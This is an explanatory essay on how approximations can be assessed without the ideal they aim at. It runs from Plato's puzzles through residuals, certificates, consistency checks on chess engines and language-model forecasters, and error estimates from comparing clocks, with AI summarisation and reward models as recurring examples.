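# Assessing an approximation to an ideal no one has observed

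## The problem of approximating something no one has observed

An approximation stands in for something that it resembles but does not match exactly. In the easiest cases, people can judge an approximation by comparing it with the original, such as a copied key with the key it copies, or 3.14 with a longer expansion of pi. Often, though, no original is available for comparison. Economists measure real markets against perfect competition, political philosophers measure existing societies against a just one, and physicists correct their thermometers towards a true temperature that no thermometer shows without error. They all judge how close something comes to a standard that none of them has observed. Philosophers have long asked when such judgements are justified. The question also has practical importance for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend,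 because those goals rarely exist in a form that anyone can compare with a system's behaviour.

Suppose a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text, writes half-page summaries of medical articles for doctors who have no time to read the articles themselves. The summaries ought to serve the reader, but nobody has ever seen the summary that would serve a particular doctor best, so nobody can compare the model's summary with it. Yet doctors say that one summary is better than another, or that a third is useless, and they are sometimes plainly right.

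The *target* is whatever an approximation ought to match. An *ideal* is a target that no one has observed, computed or otherwise obtained for comparison. An ideal in this sense need not be desirable. The exact temperature of a cup of tea is an ideal, and so is the best possible summary.

### Plato's puzzle about equal sticks

Plato's *Phaedo* (1914, translated by Harold North Fowler) contains an early statement of the difficulty. Socrates argues to his friend Simmias that equal pieces of wood are different from equality itself, because the same pieces can appear equal in one respect and unequal in another, while equality never appears unequal. Simmias agrees that the pieces fall far short of equality. He also agrees with the general principle that anyone who judges that one thing aims at being like another, but falls short of it, must already have known the other thing.

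Socrates goes on to argue in the *Phaedo* that people learn through their senses that equal things fall short of equality. To make that comparison, they must have known equality before they first used their senses, and they have used their senses since birth. So they knew equality before they were born, and what they call learning is recovering something they had forgotten. He extends the conclusion to beauty, the good, the just and the holy, but concedes that the argument has no force if such abstractions do not exist.

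The difficulty remains for a reader who rejects the idea of life before birth, because it comes from the principle that anyone who judges a thing to fall short of an ideal must already know the ideal. If that principle holds for everything, a doctor who says that a summary falls short of the best one must already know the best one, but she does not know it.

Plato may not have had approximation in mind at all. *The Shortfall of Sticks and Stones* reports that scholars have debated at length how the sticks fall short of equality, without reaching agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* favours a reading on which the shortfall has nothing to do with nearness. On this reading, Helen has her beauty in a defective way, by partaking in something else that is beautiful by its own nature, though her beauty itself is not defective.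 If that is right, two sticks of exactly the same length would fall short of equality just as two roughly matched ones do. The principle about previous knowledge applies on either reading, because Socrates states it for anything that someone judges inferior to what it resembles.

Plato's *Meno* (1924, trans. W.R.M. Lamb) raises a related puzzle about searching. Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he will look for something whose nature he does not know at all, what sort of thing he will propose to look for, and how he will know, if he finds it, that it is the thing he did not know. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what he knows, since he already knows it, or into what he does not know, since he does not know what to look for. The restatement leaves out Meno's question about recognition, which matters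 most for approximations. Even if the model did one day write the best possible summary, people would still need a way to recognize it as the best.

### Having a description without having the target

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato's own answer is that there are several ways of knowing a thing, and that a mere belief about it can be enough to begin an inquiry. Socrates demonstrates this with a slave who starts with a mixture of true and false beliefs and, guided only by questions, works out that the diagonal of a given square is the side of a square with twice the area.

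We can see what he had to start from by putting the same problem in numbers. If the given square has sides of length 1, the wanted length is the positive number whose square is 2. Someone who has never met that number can try 1.4, multiply it by itself to get 1.96, and see that the result is 0.04 short of 2. This shortfall is a *residual*, which is not the same as the distance between 1.4 and the number itself. A person can judge 1.4 this way without being acquainted with the square root of 2, as long as they have a *description* of it. A description states the conditions that a target must satisfy, and it can be available even when the target is not.

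Plato could fairly reply that anyone who has the condition already knows something about the target, and he could ask where the condition came from. But this reply reduces the previous knowledge in the *Phaedo* to knowledge of a description. The description "the positive number whose square is 2" came from whoever set the problem. It is harder to say where the description comes from for equality, justice, or a good summary.

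In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people can form the idea of perfect equality without ever having encountered it. They can often see at a glance that a yard is longer than a foot. When they misjudge lengths, they correct themselves by laying the objects side by side or measuring each one, and they then correct the measurement with a finer instrument. Once used to making corrections, they imagine a standard beyond any correction they can make, which would put every measurement exactly right. A musician whose ear becomes more delicate every day arrives at the notion of a perfect octave in the same way. Hume regarded this imagined standard as a natural but useless fiction. His objection concerns lengths and figures, which can be tested only by appearance and measurement. Numbers can be tested against an exact condition. The square root of 2 must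 give exactly 2 when squared, so 1.4142136 fails, although it is too large by less than a ten-millionth, a difference no ruler would show.

Some descriptions don't allow that kind of check. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey 2014) compares three searches. A person who has lost her keys knows what they are and recognises them when she finds them. A person looking for a geometric proof knows what result she has to prove and what counts as proving it, so she can also recognise success. But someone who knows only that he is looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could pick the object up and put it down again without recognising it.

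On Ebrey's reading, Socrates' own rules leave Meno in that last position. Other scholars, including Fine and Irwin, think Meno is worried about a mind that is blank on the subject of virtue. Ebrey objects that neither speaker has a blank mind, since "not knowing at all" earlier in the dialogue means only being unable to give a definition. Socrates wants a definition that picks out the single thing that makes every virtue a virtue. He also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know its parts, before having that definition. Under these rules, a seeker has no way to recognise the right answer. The paradox is therefore much stronger where a description gives no test that people can carry out.

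"The summary that serves this doctor best" resembles the nephew's toy. It may pick out exactly one summary, but a person holding that summary could not tell. Anyone can check whether a summary fits the description "a summary with no number that contradicts the article", but thousands of summaries do. The *admissible targets* are all the targets that fit the description and the evidence so far. "A number whose square is 2" has two, one positive and one negative, and adding the word "positive" leaves one. For the summaries there are a great many. Evidence can rule some out. For example, if the doctors turn out to use the summaries only to decide which articles to read in full, a standard that includes every dosage table is no longer admissible. Usually several targets remain, but a verdict that is the same for all of them is safe even though nobody knows which is right.

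### Four kinds of target

People can lack a target for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what an assessment has to go on.

| Kind of target | Example | Why nobody has it in hand | A version for the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described but not computed | The solution of an equation | The calculation is too long, or never ends | The shortest summary that contains all ten facts on an editor's list |
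| Hidden quantity | A temperature | Instruments give readings with errors | How much a doctor has understood, which a quiz estimates |
| Outcome of an idealised process | What people would judge on reflection | Nobody has gone through the process | The summary a doctor would choose after studying the article and every alternative |
| Standard that a procedure creates | The winner of a vote | Until the procedure has run, there is nothing to have | The summary that wins a vote among the doctors |

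An equation's description determines its solution, and more computing brings a person nearer to it. A hidden quantity exists in the world, but its value cannot be worked out from its definition. An assessor needs readings and an assumption about how they depend on the quantity. Evidence and assumptions are also needed for a hidden fact, such as whether a defendant committed an offence. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) uses the criminal trial as its example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is a guilty verdict if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of legal rules always produces it. A court may follow the law with complete care and still convict an innocent person, so a well-conducted trial does not prove that the verdict is correct.

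The idealised process is harder to classify because it may not have one definite outcome. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) distinguish between cases where working with an AI system reveals a target the person already had, refines a vague one, or forms or replaces the person's standard. They imagine a user who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would come to want a warm neighbourhood café after looking at many pictures. If a system foresaw this and drew the café at once, the user might reject the picture, having never made the comparisons that would have made the café attractive.

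This thought experiment proves less than it may seem to. If the target is by definition what the user would endorse after the process, his refusal today does not count against the café. A more damaging possibility, which Fourati and colleagues also raise, is that the process never settles, or that its outcome depends partly on how the interaction unfolds. Several targets would then remain admissible, however well anyone could predict the user.

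A standard that a procedure creates differs from all of these. Rawls speaks of pure procedural justice where there is no independent criterion for the right result, only a correct procedure whose result is right whatever it turns out to be. His example is a series of fair bets, which people enter voluntarily, with an expected gain of zero and no cheating. The distribution of cash after the last bet is fair, whatever it is. It cannot be wrong, because a distribution is right only if it results from that procedure. Nobody can therefore assess a distribution just by looking at it. Any division of the same total could have come out of fair bets, but Rawls insists that a division is fair only if the players actually made the bets.

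When a procedure determines what counts as fair, somebody may cheat, and then the distribution has no claim to fairness. Somebody may also misreport the result of a procedure that ran properly. In June 2023, according to DW's *Austria* (2023), the Austrian Social Democrats declared Hans Peter Doskozil their new chairman after a vote at a party conference. Two days later they announced that officials had made an error in transferring the votes to a spreadsheet, and that Andreas Babler had won by 317 votes to 280. The votes had already determined the winner, and the first announcement misstated the result. The assessor's evidence for a target of this kind is therefore the record of what people did, including who voted, how they voted, and whether the totals match the ballots.

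The same vote can settle one question and only estimate the answer to another. A party's vote for its chairman settles who the chairman is, but it is only an estimate of which candidate would do best in a general election, and it can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes an approach that judges group decisions by an external standard of correctness and leaves participation rights aside. By that approach, a majority of jurors can be wrong about whether the defendant did it. Theories of justice also differ on whether there is an independent standard. A utilitarian, as Rawls points out, judges every distribution by the greatest net balance of satisfaction and regards institutions as more or less imperfect means of approximating it. For Rawls, if the institutions are just and people have kept to their rules, there is no further fact that the distribution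 might fail to match. Two people who dispute whether a country's distribution of income is close to just may therefore be disagreeing about whether an independent standard exists, which data on incomes cannot settle.

If the doctors vote on summaries, their vote settles which summary they prefer but is only an estimate of which one helps them treat patients. Paid assessors who compare summaries may likewise be setting a standard themselves or estimating how well the summaries meet an existing one.

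### Four verdicts

An assessment can find the *distance* between a candidate and the target, establish an upper *bound* on that distance, produce a *ranking* of candidates, or detect a *fault*. The square root of 2 shows how much an assessment can do without the target.

- 1.4 squared is 1.96, so 1.4 is wrong. That detects a fault.
- 1.5 squared is 2.25, so the root lies between 1.4 and 1.5, and 1.4 is off by less than 0.1. That is a bound.
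- The midpoint, 1.45, has the square 2.1025, which is more than 2. The root therefore lies below the midpoint, and 1.4 is nearer to it than 1.5 is. That is a ranking.

Only the exact distance from 1.4 to the root is missing, and anyone who knew it could add it to 1.4 to get the root. So for a number on a line, Socrates' principle holds for the exact distance but not for weaker judgements. He built his argument on one of the weakest, the judgement that something falls short.

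The verdicts differ even more for summaries. Suppose an article reports a trial of a blood-pressure drug in 40 patients, several of whom had dizzy spells. Summary A mentions the dizziness but gives the number of patients as 400. Summary B gives the correct number but omits the dizziness. Summary C adds one sentence about the dizziness to Summary B.

Summary A is faulty under any target that requires truth, and a reader needs only the article to establish this. Nobody can say how far A is from the best summary, since there is no agreed unit for measuring the distance. C ranks above B as long as every admissible target counts the side effect as worth a sentence. But some admissible targets treat A's tenfold error in the size of the trial as worse than B's omission of the side effect, and others treat the omission as worse, so an assessor can know exactly what is wrong with A and B and still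 be unable to rank them. Conversely, an assessor may be able to rank two summaries that are both free of error. If doctors who read one answer more questions about the article than doctors who read the other, that supports a ranking, provided the questions cover what the doctors need. It does not show that either summary is good.

Suppose that the editor's list of ten facts is the right measure of a summary, and that the editor has looked for six of the facts and found them all. The summary then misses at most four, which is a bound on the number of missing facts. A rival summary with eight confirmed facts has a tighter bound of two, but it may still be worse, because the first summary may contain all ten facts and the rival only eight. The list is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target, so a bound on the number of missing facts limits the distance to the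 best summary only as far as the list captures what the doctor needs. An editor who reads a summary without a list and finds nothing wrong has no bound.

### Terms from the training of AI systems

The developers of the summarising model cannot show it the best summary either, but they can score the summaries it writes. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, and training adjusts an AI system to make those numbers large. Developers can write such a rule by hand, for instance by adding a point for every fact on the editor's list that the summary includes and subtracting a point for every false statement.

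A *reward model* is a reward function that developers learn from data, usually because nobody knows how to write the rule down. A reward model for summarization, for example, takes in an article and a summary and returns a number. The data are mostly *preference data*, records of which output people preferred. An annotator, someone the developers engage to assess outputs, reads two summaries of the same article and marks the better one. The record doesn't show how much better that summary was, or whether the annotator thought it was good or just less bad.

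In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces an output, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the scores come from the reward model. Developers collect preference data, fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the summaries annotators preferred, and then train the summarising model to score well on it. The annotators' choices affect the summarising model only through the reward model, which must also score summaries that no annotator has read.

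A *judge* is a person or a model that scores or compares outputs, and an *LLM judge* is a large language model in that role. Developers give it the article, one or more summaries and instructions about what makes a summary good, and it returns a score or a choice. They may use the result to report how well a finished system performs, or as the reward during training. If the judge is told to give the verdict the doctors would give, its score approximates the doctors' opinion, which may itself be only an estimate of how well the summary serves them.

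## Checking a candidate against a description of the target

Taking 1.4 as an approximation to the square root of 2 leaves a residual of 0.04, because 1.4² is 1.96. If r is the root, this residual, 2 − 1.4², equals (r − 1.4) × (r + 1.4). Since 1.4 is too small, r + 1.4 is more than 2.8, so the distance r − 1.4 must be less than 0.04 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.0143. This is a much tighter bound than the 0.1 that came from trying 1.5, but finding it requires knowing how much a square changes when the number changes, as well as the residual.

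### Residuals and the condition number

Mathematicians have completely worked out how a candidate's residual relates to its distance from the solution for systems of linear equations. People solve large systems on computers that round off at every step, so the answer is nearly always an approximation. We can write such a system as Ax = b, where x is the list of unknowns, A is the table of coefficients and b is the list of right-hand sides. The residual of a candidate x′ is b − Ax′, which anyone can compute without knowing x.

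The residual also equals A(x − x′), so it is what multiplication by A makes of the error. Multiplication by A stretches some lists of numbers more than others, where the size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The *condition number* of A is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest. An error can be no larger than the residual divided by the smallest factor, and b can be no larger than x multiplied by the largest. Combining these two facts gives the bound:

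relative error ≤ condition number × relative residual

The relative error is the size of x − x′ divided by the size of x, and the relative residual is the size of b − Ax′ divided by the size of b.

The equations u + v = 2 and u + 1.0001v = 2.0001 have the solution u = 1, v = 1. The candidate u = 2, v = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and gives 2 instead of 2.0001 in the second. Its residual is (0, 0.0001), which is about 0.0035 per cent of the size of b. Yet both unknowns are wrong by 1, a relative error of 100 per cent. The condition number is about 40,000, so the bound allows a relative error of up to about 141 per cent. On a graph, the two equations are almost parallel lines, so a point can lie on one and very close to the other while being far from where they cross.

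If we replace the second equation with u − v = 0, the solution stays the same, but the lines cross at a right angle and the condition number is 1. A candidate with the same residual of (0, 0.0001) then has a relative error of only 0.005 per cent.

A description must therefore include both the conditions and enough information for an assessor to judge how failing them relates to distance from the target. For linear equations, A contains that information, and an assessor can estimate its condition number without having x. The description "a summary with no number that contradicts the article" lacks this information. An assessor can count the wrong numbers but can't tell from the count whether one wrong number is a minor flaw or makes the summary dangerous. Reward functions have the same problem, since a small error in the scores may or may not lead a system to make much worse choices.

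### Certificates

In some problems, it is easy to find a solution that meets the conditions but hard to find the best one. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A guard at every junction would meet that condition, but the museum wants as few guards as possible. Mathematicians call this the minimum vertex cover problem, with junctions as vertices and corridors as edges. Nobody knows a method that finds the minimum quickly in every large network, so the best arrangement for a large enough museum may be an ideal no one has observed.

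A planner can still guarantee that she uses at most twice the minimum number of guards, even without knowing the minimum. She picks corridors one at a time, never picking one that shares a junction with a corridor she already has, until she can add no more. If she ends up with five, she places a guard at each end of each one, ten in all. Every corridor now has a guard, because a corridor without one would share no junction with the five, and she could have added it. No arrangement can use fewer than five guards, because the five corridors have no junctions in common and each needs its own guard, so her ten are at most twice the minimum.

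The list of five corridors is a *certificate*, a checkable object that proves a bound on a candidate's distance from the target. A sceptic can verify it with a floor plan, without trusting the planner. But the same certificate is compatible with very different distances from the target. If the museum consists of five separate corridors, five guards are enough and the planner has hired twice as many as she needs. If it has eleven junctions with a corridor between every two of them, her ten guards are the fewest possible, because leaving two junctions unguarded would leave the corridor between them unguarded.

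A better certificate can sometimes narrow the gap. In a triangle of three corridors, the planner can pick only one corridor, which proves that she needs at least one guard, but she actually needs two. Suppose she instead gives each corridor a weight, so that the weights of the corridors meeting at any junction add up to at most 1. If every corridor is covered, the number of guards is at least the total weight, because each corridor has at least one guard and each guard accounts for a weight of at most 1. In the triangle, she can give every corridor a weight of ½. The total is 1.5, and since the number of guards must be whole, she needs at least two.

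This is an instance of linear-programming duality. A linear program asks for the cheapest list of quantities x that meets a set of linear requirements. In symbols, it minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where c lists the prices. Its *dual* maximises b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Any y that meets the dual's requirements is a certificate, because for every allowed x

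c·x ≥ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≥ b·y

so no allowed x can cost less than b·y. If the program has a minimum, there is always some y for which b·y equals it exactly, and that y proves that the best candidate is the best. Problems that require whole numbers lose this guarantee. In the triangle, no weights can prove more than 1.5, and the planner has to round up to reach the true answer.

### A minimum that no procedure can confirm

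Some targets have an exact description but no general way to certify how close a candidate is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the text. A text that repeats "ab" a million times has low complexity despite its length, because one line of code can print it. Running a program that prints a text proves that the text's complexity is at most the program's length, but there is no general method for ruling out a much shorter program.

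There are only finitely many shorter programs to try, but some of them run forever, and there is no general procedure for determining which. Someone who ran them all side by side for long enough would find the shortest one that prints the text, but would not know they had found it, because a shorter program that was still running might yet print the text. This is an exact form of Meno's worry that a searcher could find the target without recognizing it.

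No procedure, however clever, can work out the complexity of every text. Suppose one could, and its code was 10,000 characters long. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all texts in order of length, applies the procedure to each, and prints the first text whose complexity is more than a million. Such a text must exist, because only finitely many programs are that short. But the new program needs little more than 10,000 characters, so the text it prints cannot have a complexity of more than a million. A procedure that is always right to within a factor of two is also impossible, because its estimates would still prove for some texts that the complexity exceeds a million.

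By contrast, enough work would identify the shortest summary that contains all ten facts on an editor's list, because the editor can finish checking any given text for those facts.

### Conditions that wrong answers also satisfy

The descriptions so far fix the target exactly. Often, though, people know only some conditions the target must satisfy, and many wrong answers satisfy them too. Software testers have long been in this position. They normally test a program by comparing its output with a correct answer, and they call the source of that answer an *oracle*. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that the oracle problem arises when checking an individual output is difficult or expensive. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by checking relations between the outputs for related inputs.

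Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes sines but has no table of correct values. She knows that sin x = sin(π − x) for every x, so she can run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, which is about 1.9416, and compare the results. If the program returns 0.932 for one and 0.911 for the other, at least one of them is wrong, though this test doesn't show which.

If the results agree, she has learned much less. A program that always returns 0 passes this test for every x, and so does one that returns twice the sine. She can catch both by adding the condition that sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Each new condition rules out more possible targets, but the tests establish that the program is correct only if exactly one function satisfies all the conditions and she can know that the program meets them for every input, including those she did not try.

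Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. Their rules specify how the correct answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way, even if no one knows what those answers are. A system that breaks such a rule must have given at least one wrong answer.

The method works even where people dispute the correct answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model already well behind the best at the time, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. They then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. People may disagree about who should get bail, but few would accept that an additional crime is a reason to grant it. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the suspect's record was worse.

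A developer could check an LLM judge in a similar way, by showing it two medical summaries and then the same two in the opposite order. If it picks a different summary the second time, one of its verdicts is wrong. But a judge that always picks the longer summary would pass this check.

### Chess engines

Chess suits consistency checks because the best engines play far better than any person and the rules supply exact relations between positions. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that gives each position a number between −1 and 1, predicting whether the player to move will lose or win.

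They used four relations. If there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the turn to move should not change the prospects of the player to move. Playing the only legal move should not change the expected result, and playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little. The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

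| Relation | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0, because the move allowed White to mate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

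Fluri and colleagues also found that random sampling understates how bad the failures can get. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied the positions and kept those where the engine's evaluations were most inconsistent. In a version of Leela with a longer search, the share of differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05 per cent with random positions to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent with the algorithm. A low failure rate therefore applies only to the positions sampled.

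It is less clear that each violation is a fault that needs fixing. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier study by Méndez and colleagues tested the engine Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from every relation it tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). The original tests had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead. With deeper searches and positions from real games, the engine was much more consistent, and the deviations disappeared beyond a certain depth for each position. Martin and colleagues concluded that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

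I think both groups can be right, because they have different targets in mind. The relations hold for a position's value under perfect play. An engine that stops searching after ten half-moves only approximates that value, and it may be working exactly as its programmers intended. A violation therefore proves that an evaluation is wrong, but not that the code contains a mistake.

Language models evaluate chess positions far less consistently than the engines do. Hu and colleagues gave six models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of pawnless positions, in which the second position was the first rotated by 180 degrees. They counted two evaluations as matching if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns (three pawns), but no model's evaluations matched for more than 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. This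 also distorted the averages. For one model, only 32 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary scores, so an average over those pairs left out most of its failures.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

No one can observe the correct probability of a future event, even afterwards, when people learn only whether it happened. But probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain, and will bet at those odds. Someone can sell her two tickets at 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. He collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is possible against a finite set of forecasts exactly when no probability distribution fits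 all of them. Forecasts that all fit some distribution are *coherent*.

Fluri and colleagues put related questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and scored each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 gave an event and its negation probabilities whose sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Its inconsistency score exceeded 0.2 in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 68.6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo.

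They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Its rate of strong violations fell to 2.9 per cent on negation, but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on reworded questions and to 68.6 per cent on Bayes' rule. This is a small experiment with an old model, but it shows that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not fix the others.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the checks to ten relations and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the early models trained to reason at length before answering, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites.

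More recent models still give incoherent forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small loss, 0.3833 for a small gain, and 0.8167 for a return in either range, although the first two add up to 0.7833.

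A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the combined one. The payouts cancel, and he keeps about 0.0111 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar use duality to show that the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent. Here, raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by 0.0111 or more. The bets are therefore a certificate, like the planner's five corridors, but of a minimum error rather than a maximum.

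The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar could also run the test on returns ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when they asked for all fourteen probabilities in one query. An irrelevant remark in the prompt could increase its incoherence about tenfold.

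What a consistency check measures therefore depends on how the questions are asked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats coherence across separate conversations as a stronger requirement than coherence within one. The way of asking may also explain a more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most language models did very well on two consistency scores. Those scores compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible outcomes of a single event, and a model that considers the outcomes together can easily make their probabilities fit.

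### Being consistent and wrong

Suppose two horses, A and B, race each other often and A wins 80 per cent of the time. One forecaster gives A a 20 per cent chance and B 80 per cent before every race. Her forecasts are coherent, so no bettor can make a Dutch book against her. Another forecaster gives A 75 per cent and B 30 per cent, which add up to 105 per cent.

We can compare them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many races, the coherent forecaster scores about 0.52 and the incoherent one about 0.17. Swapping the horses' names in a good forecast preserves every logical relation but makes the forecast terrible. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is certain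 that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent, and is coherent whatever anyone asks.

Real models that are more consistent also tend to be more accurate. In the stock-market experiment, ranking the fifteen models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depends heavily on the check. A check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. They accept that the overall pattern arises partly because better models are better at both consistency and accuracy. A correlation with that cause might not hold if developers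 started training models to be consistent.

Consistency can supply a training signal long before anyone knows the outcomes, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty for incoherence. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler approach, building a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers so that no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything would pass three of their ten checks.

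Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why adjusting the numbers achieves so little. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. The smallest repair sets both forecasts to 45 per cent. If the true probabilities are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it wrong.

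Even in the second case, the repair brings the two forecasts, taken together, closer to the truth, reducing the sum of their squared errors from 0.04 to 0.025. Replacing incoherent forecasts with the coherent ones nearest in squared error always reduces this sum, provided the true probabilities satisfy the conditions. But the improvement may be small, and here a person who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

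Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts removed every inconsistency they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.79 per cent. A language model with no training for the task also produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but made the Brier score 3.98 per cent worse. Their own method trains a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions before revising the probabilities. It left some inconsistencies but improved the Brier score by 9.32 per cent. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.67 per cent, so most of the gain came from the evidence GPT-5.1 collected about each question.

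## Estimating errors from disagreement between approximations

Sometimes people have several approximations to a target but no independent way to check any of them. If two thermometers in a cup of tea read 61 and 64 degrees, at least one of them is wrong by 1.5 degrees or more, whatever the true temperature is, but the readings don't show which one. With a third thermometer and an assumption about how the errors are related, people can estimate how large each thermometer's errors usually are.

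### Three clocks

Engineers who build very stable clocks may have no better clock to test them with, so they compare the clocks with one another. A common method for three clocks, the *three-cornered hat*, measures a clock's errors by their *variance*, the average squared distance of the errors from their own average. A clock that is always one minute slow has a variance of zero, so the method measures how steady a clock is, not whether it shows the right time. Engineers use a version of variance called the Allan variance, which tracks changes in a clock's rate, but the algebra is the same.

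Subtracting clock B's reading from clock A's removes the true time and leaves A's error minus B's error. If the errors are independent, so that knowing one clock's error would not help anyone predict another's, their variances add:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B)

The same holds for the other two pairs. If we add the variances of the two pairs that contain A and subtract the variance of the pair that doesn't, we are left with twice the variance of A. So

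var(A) = (var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)) ÷ 2

Suppose the engineers compare the clocks many times and find a variance of 5 for the difference between A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. The formula gives A a variance of (5 + 10 − 13) ÷ 2 = 1. It gives B a variance of 4 and C a variance of 9. The engineers can therefore estimate each clock's variance and rank all three without knowing the true time.

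Now suppose that changes in room temperature shift all three clocks by the same amount at once, adding an error with a variance of 100. The true variances are then 101, 104 and 109. But the new error cancels out of every difference, so the pair variances are still 5, 10 and 13, and the estimates are still 1, 4 and 9. A *shared error* is an error common to several approximations, so comparing them with each other does not reveal it, however many times the comparison is repeated.

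An error that only two of the clocks share can be even more misleading. If A and B are in the room with the changing temperature and C is elsewhere, the pair variances become 5, 110 and 113. The formula still gives variances of 1 for A and 4 for B, but gives 109 for C. The true values are 101, 104 and 9, so the best clock looks by far the worst.

When clocks receive the same corrections, errors in those corrections can affect all of them and cancel in the differences between clocks. Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, describe a timing device for astronomers that uses satellite signals to correct its own oscillator. They compared three units, and in some tests they stopped two of them from using certain satellites, so that the units shared less than about half of their satellites. Less overlap can expose errors that had cancelled, but using fewer satellites can also make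 each unit noisier, so greater disagreement did not necessarily come from shared errors. Lau and colleagues treat the differences between pairs as their main result, and the estimates for single clocks as dependent on further assumptions.

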